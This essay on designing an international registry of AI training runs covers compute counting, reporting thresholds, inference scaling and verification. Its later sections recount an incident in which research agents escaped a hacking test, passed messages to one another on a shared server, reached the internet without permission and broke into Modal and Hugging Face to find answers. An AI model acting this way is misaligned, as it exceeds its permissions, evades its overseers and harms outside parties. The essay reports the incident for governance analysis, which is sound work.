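When one company modifies another's model, the Commission treats the modifying company as the provider, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. It does not simply add the two amounts together. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so another company could use up to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming the provider.

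The Commission made the limit relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Training a model with ten times as many parameters on the same extra text takes ten times the compute. This is a reason for a relative limit, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be a third. The Commission says only that it expects a change of that size to be significant, and that few modifications currently reach it.

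If a company modifying a model doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit would therefore be 10^26 FLOP if the developer had published the figure, and about 30 times lower if the company had no way to estimate it. The lower limit is a sensible precaution, but it means that a modifier's duties can depend on how open the original developer was.

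Successive modifications are even harder to count. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original training computation to a model, the final version has had almost twice the original amount. Each company might still stay below the limit, because the guidelines don't specify whether earlier changes by others count. If the original developer had done the same work, all of it would have counted towards the model's total. The easiest remedy for a registry is to keep a running total of the computation used for the original model and each successive modification, and make each company declare its own part once that total crosses the threshold.

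### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips calculate faster with numbers stored in shorter, less precise formats. Nvidia's H100, for example, does about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format, so the estimate from the model stays the same if a developer switches from 16 bits to 8. The hardware estimate also works if the developer uses the chips' peak speed for the format used in the run. Using the 8-bit speed for a 16-bit run, or the reverse, would make the total wrong by about a factor of two.

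If operations in every number format count equally, two runs of 10^26 FLOP can differ twofold in chip time and electricity, so the total is a less accurate measure of how much hardware a run occupied. A registry could instead give shorter formats less weight, much as American export controls multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits. But if an 8-bit run produces a model nearly as good as a 16-bit run does, counting it as half the size would understate it and let developers halve their declared totals by changing format. Equal counting seems the better choice for a registry. The AI Act's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so a registry should also count integer operations, as *Training Compute Thresholds* does.

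### When a developer can know

Because a developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens, it can usually tell before pre-training starts whether the run will cross a threshold. Utilisation matters less for this forecast than the hardware formula implies, because chips that work faster than expected finish the same job sooner, unless the developer uses the spare time to train for longer. The number of chips is still a useful check. In the example run, the chips would have to average less than 13% of peak over the 90 days to stay below 10^26 FLOP.

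The Commission tells developers whose first estimate falls below the threshold to keep tracking actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, because later decisions can push the total over it. A developer might plan 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training, then decide after seeing good results to add 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. It would not know that the model would cross 10^26 until it made that decision, which could be months after pre-training began. A developer that merges models might not know until the day it combines them.

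## Where should the reporting threshold be set, and how should it change?

Once governments agree on how to count compute, they have to choose the total at which a run becomes reportable. American laws use 10^26 FLOP and the EU uses 10^25, but nobody has shown that models become dangerous at either level. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 when the Biden administration picked that number in 2023. xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. Even without a known danger point, a threshold can still be useful if it separates the few runs governments want reported from thousands of others.

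### Why compute became the trigger

*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the fullest defence of using compute to set the threshold. They argue that more compute generally lowers a model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts its data, and that models with a lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm, because criminals can achieve more with them and more people come to depend on them. All of these relationships are imprecise. Models got worse at some tasks as they grew, for example, and the harm they cause depends on who wants to attack and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

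Heim and Koessler recommend a compute threshold anyway, mostly for practical reasons. Compute is a single number that a developer can calculate before training starts, and a chip supplier could check it without seeing the model's design. It also tracks the cost of training. At a rent of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, which they admit is optimistic, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million and one of 10^25 about $7 million, so either threshold spares universities and most start-ups. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that a group of influential Chinese scholars has also advocated compute thresholds, which helps the case for using them in an international registry.

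A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who shrinks a run to avoid reporting it gets a weaker model if the design and training method stay the same. Evading a threshold based on a particular test would be much easier, since a company could tune its model to do badly on that test. But training methods can change, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation and the reuse of existing models as ways to get similar ability from a run below the threshold.

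Because compute is a crude proxy, Heim and Koessler would use it only as a first filter. US environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before starting a full risk assessment. For AI, crossing the threshold would trigger reporting and testing, and the test results would determine the safety measures. Heim and Koessler add that stricter duties call for higher thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further, arguing that compute should never decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. By that standard, a compute threshold is appropriate for a registry but not for a treaty that bans runs above a set size.

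### Hooker's objection, and what has happened since

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argued that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. Its main evidence was the progress of small models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best scores for models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

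Comparing parameter counts exaggerates the difference between the models, because compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule of thumb, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10^24, a fivefold difference in compute compared with a twentyfold difference in parameters. Llama still comfortably outperformed Falcon, so better data and methods clearly contributed a lot to its performance.

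Hooker also objected that compute doesn't account for what a developer does to make a model safer. If two developers use the same amount of compute and only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, both models fall into the same category. This matters if the threshold determines how strictly a government treats a model, but less so if crossing it only means filling in a form.

Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link to be gradual, and thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. Within weeks of the August 2024 version of their paper, OpenAI released o1, which used reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that o1-mini, a smaller version, outperformed many frontier models in maths and coding but was almost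 certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A few months later, o3-mini matched o1 in both subjects.

Two other cases from 2025 pose an even bigger problem for compute thresholds. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched o1 in maths and coding, by the company's own tests. It was built on a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning added little, so R1 stayed below even the EU's threshold. Epoch AI also concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, although GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch thought OpenAI could, for the time being, gain more by putting extra compute into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. It expected runs to grow again afterwards, but the leading closed developers haven't published the totals that would confirm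 this.

Hooker was right that compute is a poor way to rank individual models, but it is a much better way to find the companies at the frontier. A registry with a threshold of 10^26 operations would have included OpenAI because of GPT-4.5, however much compute GPT-5 used, and small models often learn from large ones that would be listed. DeepSeek is the most important exception for an international registry, because other governments would have received no filing from a developer they very much wanted to know about.

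The shift in methods also makes declarations less informative. When capability came mainly from increasingly large pre-training runs, a regulator could track chips and electricity and roughly predict what the next model would be able to do, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. Each new method that adds capability without much compute makes that prediction less reliable.

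### How many runs would have to be declared

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26.

Kumar and Manning start from the world's total AI compute and divide it up. One analysis put the total's growth at 3.4-fold a year, while past training runs suggested 6.3-fold. Giving the first figure three times the weight of the second produces about 4.1-fold, which they used. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They also assumed that each year's largest run would use between 5% and 50% of this training share. They spread the rest over smaller runs in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, when runs within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the compute. They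 then repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions.

The table gives their median forecast of the cumulative count, with the 90% range in brackets.

| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

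The medians are probably too low because Kumar and Manning worked from Epoch's database of notable models, which includes only models that are costly, widely used, highly cited, record-breaking or historically important. They say the omissions matter most for models far smaller than the frontier. Early counts also suggest the medians are low. Epoch had found about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, six of them from the previous two months. At that pace there would have been about 55 by December, which is above the median of 45 but within the forecast range.

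Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within its 90% range. This test is weaker than it sounds because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the years being tested. A separate Epoch projection, which Maldonado cites, is reasonably close to theirs, with roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

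The forecast covers only released models. A registry of runs would also list abandoned runs and models that companies keep for themselves, so it would receive more filings than the table implies. Even so, the numbers are small. The median forecast for 2028 is 34 new models above 10^26, fewer than one a week. At 10^25, the upper end of the range is 105, about two a week.

Kumar and Manning worry that growth on this scale could overstretch regulators, and it might if each model needed testing and an audit. But a registry that only receives notices could easily handle it. The number of entries is therefore a poor reason to choose a threshold of 10^26 over 10^25, at least for the next few years.

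### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Methods improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* every year, a fixed threshold is ten times too high after

*t* = log 10 / log *g* years.

If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a result that once took 10^26 FLOP needs only 10^25 after about 2.1 years. The same reduction takes 1.7 years if efficiency improves fourfold each year, and about 1.3 years if it improves sixfold.

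Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a little under threefold a year. Its range was five to fourteen months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold. Sixfold is somewhat above Epoch's range. The current rate is quite uncertain because Epoch's data stop before reasoning models arrived.

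Estimates of algorithmic progress can depend as much on the accuracy level chosen as on the data. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) measured how fast the compute needed to recognise images was falling. For models that label 60% of test images correctly, it halved about every 7.7 months. For 88%, near the best result at the time, it halved every 0.67 months. Over a year that would mean a 250,000-fold improvement, which is implausible. The figure more likely shows that these estimates become unstable close to the frontier, where a registry needs them.

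Efficiency gains could also speed up. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that developers are trying hard to automate their own research. If an AI system discovered a much more efficient design, the next model might match its predecessor with far less compute, and a threshold could go out of date between annual reviews.

One response is to lower the threshold as fast as methods improve. Suppose the American figure of 10^26 FLOP, chosen in October 2023, was meant to mark a certain level of capability. When Larkfield starts its run in March 2027, the equivalent would be about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP if methods improve threefold a year, or 2.6 × 10^23 if they improve sixfold. At the 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26, those runs would cost about $1.8 million and $180,000. Many university laboratories could afford the second, so the registry would grow beyond a few dozen companies and become much harder to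 run.

Heim and Koessler accept that better methods create a dilemma. Better methods make smaller runs more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but they also let more small organisations reach any given level of capability, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler think the threshold should fall no faster than methods improve. Defenders get better tools too, and if experience shows that a level of capability is less dangerous than people feared, the threshold should rise.

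The amount of compute a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, which lets more companies cross a threshold but doesn't make a model of a given size more dangerous. The EU AI Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons to amend its threshold, but Heim and Koessler suspect this wording reflects a misunderstanding.

### Tying the threshold to the largest run

A registry could require a declaration for any run that uses at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far, instead of setting a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning expect this rule to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of about 6 to 35. On the median forecast, the registry's workload would hardly grow. The threshold would also rise with the largest run, so nobody would have to renegotiate it.

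A relative threshold keeps the workload steady and identifies the leading developers, but it gradually stops identifying those who reach a level of capability that once worried governments. Suppose the largest known run in mid-2025 was Grok 4, at Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year. By March 2027 the record would be about 5 × 10^27, and the threshold would be a tenth of that, or 5 × 10^26. Larkfield's run of 2 × 10^26 would go undeclared, although it would use twice the compute that defines the frontier in American rules. Better methods would make this omission more serious, since a run of that size should produce a much stronger model in 2027 than it would have in 2023.

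Tying the threshold to the largest declared run also reveals that run's size. If the threshold is a tenth of that run, and the secretariat announces a threshold of 5 × 10^26, every competitor knows that somebody has declared a run of 5 × 10^27. The secretariat could limit this by rounding the figure or updating it only once a year. If the largest run went undeclared, the threshold would be too low, though that error would at least bring in more runs.

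Hooker suggests a threshold that adjusts to a percentile of the models released that year. A company planning a run in January can't know what will be released over the rest of the year, so the registry would have to use the previous year's models. The threshold would also depend on which models the registry counted. Developers publish huge numbers of tiny models, so the top 1% of all models would be a very different group from the top 1% of those Epoch lists as notable.

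Using two thresholds avoids the worst of this. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) proposes adding a second, lower threshold alongside 10^26, because a smaller model can become more capable when it is given more compute to answer each question. A registry could require a short notice (the company, the expected compute and the dates) for every run above a fixed 10^25, and full details only for runs that use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. Larkfield would then file the short notice. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would add only about 17 models in 2027. The true number would be higher, because their database misses more models at that size, but it would probably be manageable. American negotiators would presumably resist the lower threshold, since their own laws use 10^26. DeepSeek's R1 would have fallen below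 even 10^25.

Separate thresholds for particular fields have worked less well. Hooker notes that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM used six times the Biden order's 10^23 threshold for biological models without appearing to pose a new kind of risk. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data just under half of its training data. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a biological threshold makes sense at all, since data quality seems to matter more for these models than size. Asking every developer above the general threshold to say whether it used biological data would be simpler, though it wouldn't cover small specialised models.

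### Triggers based on what a model can do

Capability is closer than compute to what governments care about, so several proposals use it directly. The May 2024 version of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor later vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and also any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the second test was meant to keep the law from going out of date as methods improved. This was an odd benchmark, because nobody outside a laboratory could have seen a model of that size until Grok 3 came out in 2025.

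A reporting threshold based only on capabilities can't give advance notice of a training run, because there is no model to test yet. Test results also shift with small changes in the wording of a question, and a company can choose tests on which its model does badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look. That would be bad because the public depends heavily on developers' own research into what their models can do.

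Capability works better as a supplement to a compute threshold. A registry could require a late declaration for any run, whatever its size, once the developer's own tests show that the model matches the weakest listed frontier model. This rule would have covered DeepSeek's R1, but only after most of its training was over. Developers would have less reason to avoid testing under this rule, because the duty is light and they already test their models against competitors' to sell them.

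*Training Compute Thresholds* also considers "effective compute", which multiplies the compute used by an estimate of how much more efficient methods have become. In principle, a threshold based on this measure would not become outdated as methods improve. But developers would have to reveal how good their methods are, which is among their most valuable secrets, and there is no agreed way to measure the improvement. Heim and Koessler recommend that companies use the measure only internally for now.

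The Institute for Law & AI describes a lesser-known option, which is to base the trigger on how well officials understand a model. American chemicals law treats any substance missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's list as new and subjects it to extra control. By analogy, a model would count as frontier only until regulators became familiar with models like it. This suits a registry, since its purpose is to inform regulators about unfamiliar models. But someone would have to decide before training starts which planned runs are unfamiliar, and would probably fall back on compute.

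### Triggers based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than training methods, so legislators would need to revise this threshold less often than one for models. Covered companies would report on their activities at regular intervals, and no one would need to argue about when a modified model becomes a new one.

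Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections to a threshold based on company spending. The first is that a company might split its spending between subsidiaries. They reply that banking and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. The harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to firms spending well below $1 billion. They say frontier companies would need special rules even then, but acknowledge having no very good answer for everybody else.

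A spending trigger would determine which companies must report, but not which runs. Larkfield would pay roughly $280 million to $420 million to rent its chips for the run, so whether it passed the billion-dollar line would depend on its spending on staff, experiments and other models. If it did, it would still need to know whether to declare a small test run. A rule based on company spending therefore also needs a compute threshold, though that threshold could be much lower because only a handful of well-funded companies would have to apply it.

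Revenue, which California uses to decide who bears the heavier duties, is a worse test for a registry. It is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to comply with complicated rules, but a poor guide to what the company is training. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A defence ministry's laboratory has no revenue. California also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing company could complete a very large run before its higher revenue counted.

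Some proposals combine the tests. ARI, an American advocacy group, suggests covering developers that have started a run of at least 10^26 FLOP and have also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Under the early SB 1047, a model had to meet only one of two tests, so the bill covered more models as methods improved. The final version required both 10^26 FLOP and a cost above $100 million, so more models would have fallen outside it as compute got cheaper. At the rate chip prices have been falling, $100 million buys about 40% more compute each year, so a fixed cost floor works like a compute threshold that rises every year. New York's original RAISE Act had the same $100 million floor and also covered distilled models, but according to Maldonado the 2026 amendments removed both provisions.

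Money is a particularly poor measure for an international registry. Electricity subsidies, exchange rates and chip discounts all affect what a run costs, and a company that owns its chips can choose what price to charge itself. A government laboratory may not publish accounts. Hooker, despite her doubts about compute thresholds, accepts that a count of operations stays the same whatever hardware a developer uses, and that cloud companies could estimate it. The count also doesn't depend on the country where the run takes place, which is a strong reason for states to keep compute as the main trigger and use spending, if at all, to decide how much detail a company must give.

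### Who changes the number

Regulators should expect to revise the threshold. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, defined by how many million theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the limit. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to protect American manufacturers, and eventually the measure itself became obsolete, leaving the controls ineffective at best for several years. Whoever revises an AI threshold should therefore be able to change the unit of measurement as well as the number.

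Heim and Koessler want regulators to consider every couple of months whether a threshold needs changing, or more often if methods improve faster. Legal changes take longer. In the EU, the Commission can amend the figure by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. In the United States, a federal agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them, which takes from several months to several years. White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. Agencies can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for new limits on chip sales to China. In California, officials can only recommend changes each year, and the legislature has to pass them.

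In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended the rule that judges must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, which makes it harder for agencies to update a threshold. If a future statute used only the phrase "frontier model", the agency would risk a lawsuit each time it set a new number. The Institute for Law & AI advises Congress to give the agency explicit power to set and update the definition. Even explicit power over the number might not let the agency switch from compute to another measure.

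A treaty is slower still to change. One legislature can amend a statute by majority vote, but amending a treaty normally requires a new negotiation and then approval in each country, which in the United States usually takes two-thirds of the Senate. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment generally doesn't bind members that reject it, so different thresholds could apply to different states in the same registry. If an amendment took three years and efficiency improved threefold each year, the old threshold would end up 27 times too high for the capability it was meant to mark. With sixfold annual improvement, it would be 216 times too high.

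Governments would bargain over the reporting threshold for reasons unrelated to safety. A country whose largest runs fell just under the threshold would have reason to oppose lowering it. If every change needed unanimous consent, that country could keep its runs out of the registry by withholding its consent.

The treaty could avoid this problem by stating the purpose and a formula, and leaving the number to an annex that members can change more easily, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for some technical matters. A technical committee could check the evidence every quarter and publish one new figure each October for runs starting in the next calendar year. The figure would apply unless a set share of members objected, and if they couldn't agree on a replacement, the formula's result would stand. The treaty could also fix outer limits, say 10^24 and 10^27, so that the committee would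 have to go back to governments before setting a threshold low enough to cover small university projects or high enough to exempt nearly everyone. Under this schedule, Larkfield would have known in October whether it had to report, before signing its chip contract on 11 January.

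## What would a registry fail to show?

If every developer declared every large run accurately and on time, governments would know each run's size, its dates and what the developer expected from it. They would know much less about what the finished model could do, because that also depends on choices people make after training.

### More computation per answer

Reasoning models do better when they work on a question for longer, trying several approaches and checking the results. This extra computation is inference, so it doesn't count towards the model's training total. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates that increasing inference tenfold often improves a model as much as increasing pre-training three- to tenfold. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 when it gets 10,000 times the usual inference.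 His rule of thumb puts the equivalent at about 6 × 10^26, and his range runs from 10^26 to 10^28. Whichever figure is right, the training run would be a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one.

This is cheap for anyone with only a few hard questions. Suppose the model has 10^11 active parameters and usually writes 1,000 tokens per answer. Generating 10,000 times as many tokens would take 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 1.4 hours on one of Larkfield's chips, which would cost $3 to $4 to rent. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train, so the cost might be several times higher. Even so, one eight-chip server could answer a hundred such questions in a few days.

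Not every model can use that much inference. Ord notes that many methods stop improving after the model has run for a certain time, and that raising that limit takes substantial research. But OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. The gains are also largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Worryingly, this includes hacking, since a computer can check whether a break-in worked.

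*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of what a model can do. Ord explains that this is hard to put into a threshold because inference compute depends on the user, unlike training compute, which is fixed for each model. The same model could therefore be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another.

Existing compute rules don't count inference compute. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the EU AI Act, the revoked Biden order and Britain's emerging voluntary code, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference. The comparison is short and leaves out China, but China's measures don't count inference compute either.

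Ansari then rates 20 ways of governing inference directly. Fifteen already have some commercial basis, because cloud companies count tokens for billing, identify their customers, limit how fast each one can use a model, filter outputs and suspend accounts. For an international agreement, he thinks five measures would matter most:

- secure hardware that vouches for which model produced an answer
- signed records of the tools a model used
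- reports of capability tests
- monitoring of inference across data centres in different countries
- limits on the countries where a model may run

These ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five. A "deployable" rating means only that a product exists, which Ansari admits guarantees little. None of the 20 measures is adequate against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure, and 17 fail outright. This is a serious problem for an international scheme, which would most need to cover rival states. Monitoring inference also means monitoring what people ask, which Ansari considers legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. Recording a few dozen training runs a year is far less intrusive.

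### Tools and small changes

Developers also make models more capable by surrounding them with software, often called scaffolding, that lets a model run code, search the web, keep notes between sessions or divide a job among many copies of itself. Ansari observes that a fairly modest model can become a powerful agent this way. Building the software doesn't change the model's parameters, so it isn't training and there is no run to declare. Larkfield's entry would look the same whether its model answered one question at a time or ran as a thousand cooperating copies with access to the company's code.

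A registry could also miss small amounts of further training. Training a model with a trillion active parameters on another billion tokens would use 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.003% of Larkfield's run, and the chips would cost roughly $8,000 to $13,000 to rent. A registry could require a filing for every change to a listed model, but a popular open model may have thousands of modified versions. Governments also couldn't tell the purpose of the training from the amount of compute, since training a model to read X-rays could take as much as training it to write malicious software. Ansari cites research showing that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training, so the changes that most concern governments may be among the smallest.

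### Inside the company

Larkfield would have to declare its run even if it kept the model in-house, but the entry wouldn't show governments how the company's staff used the model, how many copies they ran or which safeguards they had switched off.

Ord is also concerned that companies could use inference to speed up training. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, improved by searching through possible moves, training itself to predict the results of the search, and then searching again using the improved predictions. After 40 days it played at roughly the level of a human professional without searching, and far above any human when it did search. Ord says it is unclear whether the same cycle would work for language models. If it did, a company's best model could improve quickly while the public and the government still judged AI by the last release. A registry would count the computation,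 but under the 20% rule for amendments, Larkfield could add almost 4 × 10^25 FLOP of such training before it had to update its entry. Ord therefore wants companies to disclose their models' current capabilities and their immediate plans to increase them.

Safety is even harder to declare, because a company can report only what it knows. After this summer's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the model's agents had increasingly probed parts of the system they were not supposed to touch, and that the training had rewarded this. OpenAI established the pattern only in a later review, after using lessons from the attack to improve its monitoring software, so an honest declaration in May could not have mentioned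 it.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure the models' full hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026). The table compares what governments could have learned from a registry of runs and from incident reports, using dates from OpenAI's account.

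| Date | What happened | From a registry of runs | From incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June | OpenAI starts reinforcement learning on several research models | New entries or additions to old ones, with sizes and dates | Nothing yet |
| 12 and 26 May | An agent leaves a message for others on a shared server; another reaches the internet without permission | Nothing new | An early warning, if the rules covered near misses |
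| 4 to 8 July | Agents overload the server; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing | Nothing new | A second warning |
| 9 to 13 July | Agents break into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, then into Hugging Face | Nothing new | A report of serious harm to outsiders |
| 16 to 21 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack; OpenAI traces it to its own models and says so | The model's origins and any related models | A full account |

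Before the attack, a registry would have given governments the information in the first row. OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models. It hasn't published the compute for either, but the main model would probably have crossed a threshold of 10^26. Officials would have known that OpenAI was developing new models it might never sell, and they could have asked to test them. They would not have learned that the safeguards were off, or that a server used for installing software gave the agents a way to reach the internet.

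Most of what made the attack possible happened during inference. OpenAI says the agents chiefly responsible were using extremely large amounts of reasoning, and that the models used a substantial amount of inference compute just to find a way to the internet. The agents then used the shared server as a message board to pool their discoveries. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the board. The agents looked for answers elsewhere instead of giving up. GPT-5.6 Sol took part too, but the research model drove the main break-in, so two models of similar size played quite different roles.

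Incident reports could have given much earlier warning. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to the July outage didn't grasp their significance. If the company had been required to report unauthorised internet access within 15 days, the deadline California sets for more serious incidents, officials would have known by mid-June, nearly four weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, assuming the team had recognised the behaviour as reportable. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the break-in when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

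The record of those early weeks also comes largely from OpenAI itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

Current laws don't clearly require the reports that would have helped. California's rule on loss of control applies only if someone is hurt. Even when a report is due, it goes to state officials and may have parts removed as trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025), so other governments have no right to see it. TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI* reports that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them. But the Commission later found the companies' voluntary information inadequate and asked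 for more. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt the AI Act covers tests on models that are not yet on the market, while a Commission official argued that it can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems".

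OpenAI's announcement also led Anthropic to review more than 140,000 of its own test runs, in which it found three cases of its models entering other organisations' systems. A list of training runs would not have prompted that review.

### How much warning a registry can give

Defenders of registries usually reply that a registry is only a warning indicator and shouldn't be expected to capture every risk. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter, and Ansari calls them a useful "pre-screen" that is necessary but not sufficient. Whether this reply works depends on how closely large training runs still correspond to the models governments should worry about.

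Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a training threshold is effective only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Barnett, who works at MIRI, discusses a threshold above which training would be banned, but a registry needs both conditions too. If either failed, a registry could accurately list every run that had to be registered and still leave out the models governments most needed to know about.

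Developers might learn to spread a large run over many small sites that nobody monitors. Better methods also let smaller runs produce stronger models, and Barnett puts the yearly improvement anywhere between threefold and sixtyfold. He is less worried about inference, since dangerous amounts of it might need large clusters that governments already monitor. That is plausible for large-scale use, since a million of the long answers described earlier would occupy more than 8,000 chips for a week. But someone who needed only a hundred could use a single server, and a registry of runs wouldn't list the clusters anyway.

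Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that nobody can yet prove they have deleted every copy. Governments therefore need to know before a run ends if it has produced something dangerous. Advance notice can give them that warning, but only if officials act on it during training. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another during a training run, so officials who waited until the end to start testing would have been too late.

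A registry is most useful for showing governments where to look. Longer reasoning, better tools and fine-tuning all build on an existing model, and a compute threshold can usually find the companies that train the strongest ones. A registry is much less useful when no new entries appear. A few months without any could mean that progress had slowed or that developers were getting more from the models they already had, and a government couldn't tell which from the registry.

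Barnett's minimum for transparency is mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI chips, with protection for whistleblowers. It doesn't include notice of individual training runs, though monitoring them is central to the ban he describes. A duty to report incidents would have done more than a registry to prevent the July attack. But such a duty depends on companies recognising incidents and on officials knowing which companies should report to them. A registry could help officials identify those companies.

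## How could declarations be checked?

A registry is useful only if its entries are true and none are missing, which specialists call correctness and completeness. Larkfield's entry describes a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 60,000 chips between 1 March and 7 June 2027. An inspector can test its correctness by visiting the data centre, counting the chips, reading the logs and asking for saved copies of the model. To test completeness, the inspector would have to establish that Larkfield carried out no other large run anywhere and that no other developer failed to declare one. This is much harder, because for an undeclared run the registry gives no address to visit or figures to check.

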